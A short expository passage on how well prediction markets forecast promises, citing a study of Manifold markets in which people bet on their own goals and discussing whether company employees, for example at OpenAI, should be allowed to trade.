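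Prediction markets reward people for being right and can update within minutes, but they still need a resolution criterion, and traders may lack the relevant information. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 markets on Manifold in which people invited bets on their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. "Yes" outcomes happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets on outside events.

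Much of the correction came late. Trades by the person concerned accounted for 38% of the movement toward the right answer, compared with 9% for the creators of markets on outside events. Traders might be less generous to OpenAI than to a stranger writing a thesis, so prices for company promises could err in the opposite direction. But traders would have the same trouble finding out what the insider knows. Chen and colleagues also found that correcting the prices for past bias improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, mainly because the prices didn't separate successes from failures well enough.

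Letting a company's employees trade might make the prices more accurate. It would also let them profit from confidential information, and an executive who had bet that the company would break a promise could make money by breaking it.
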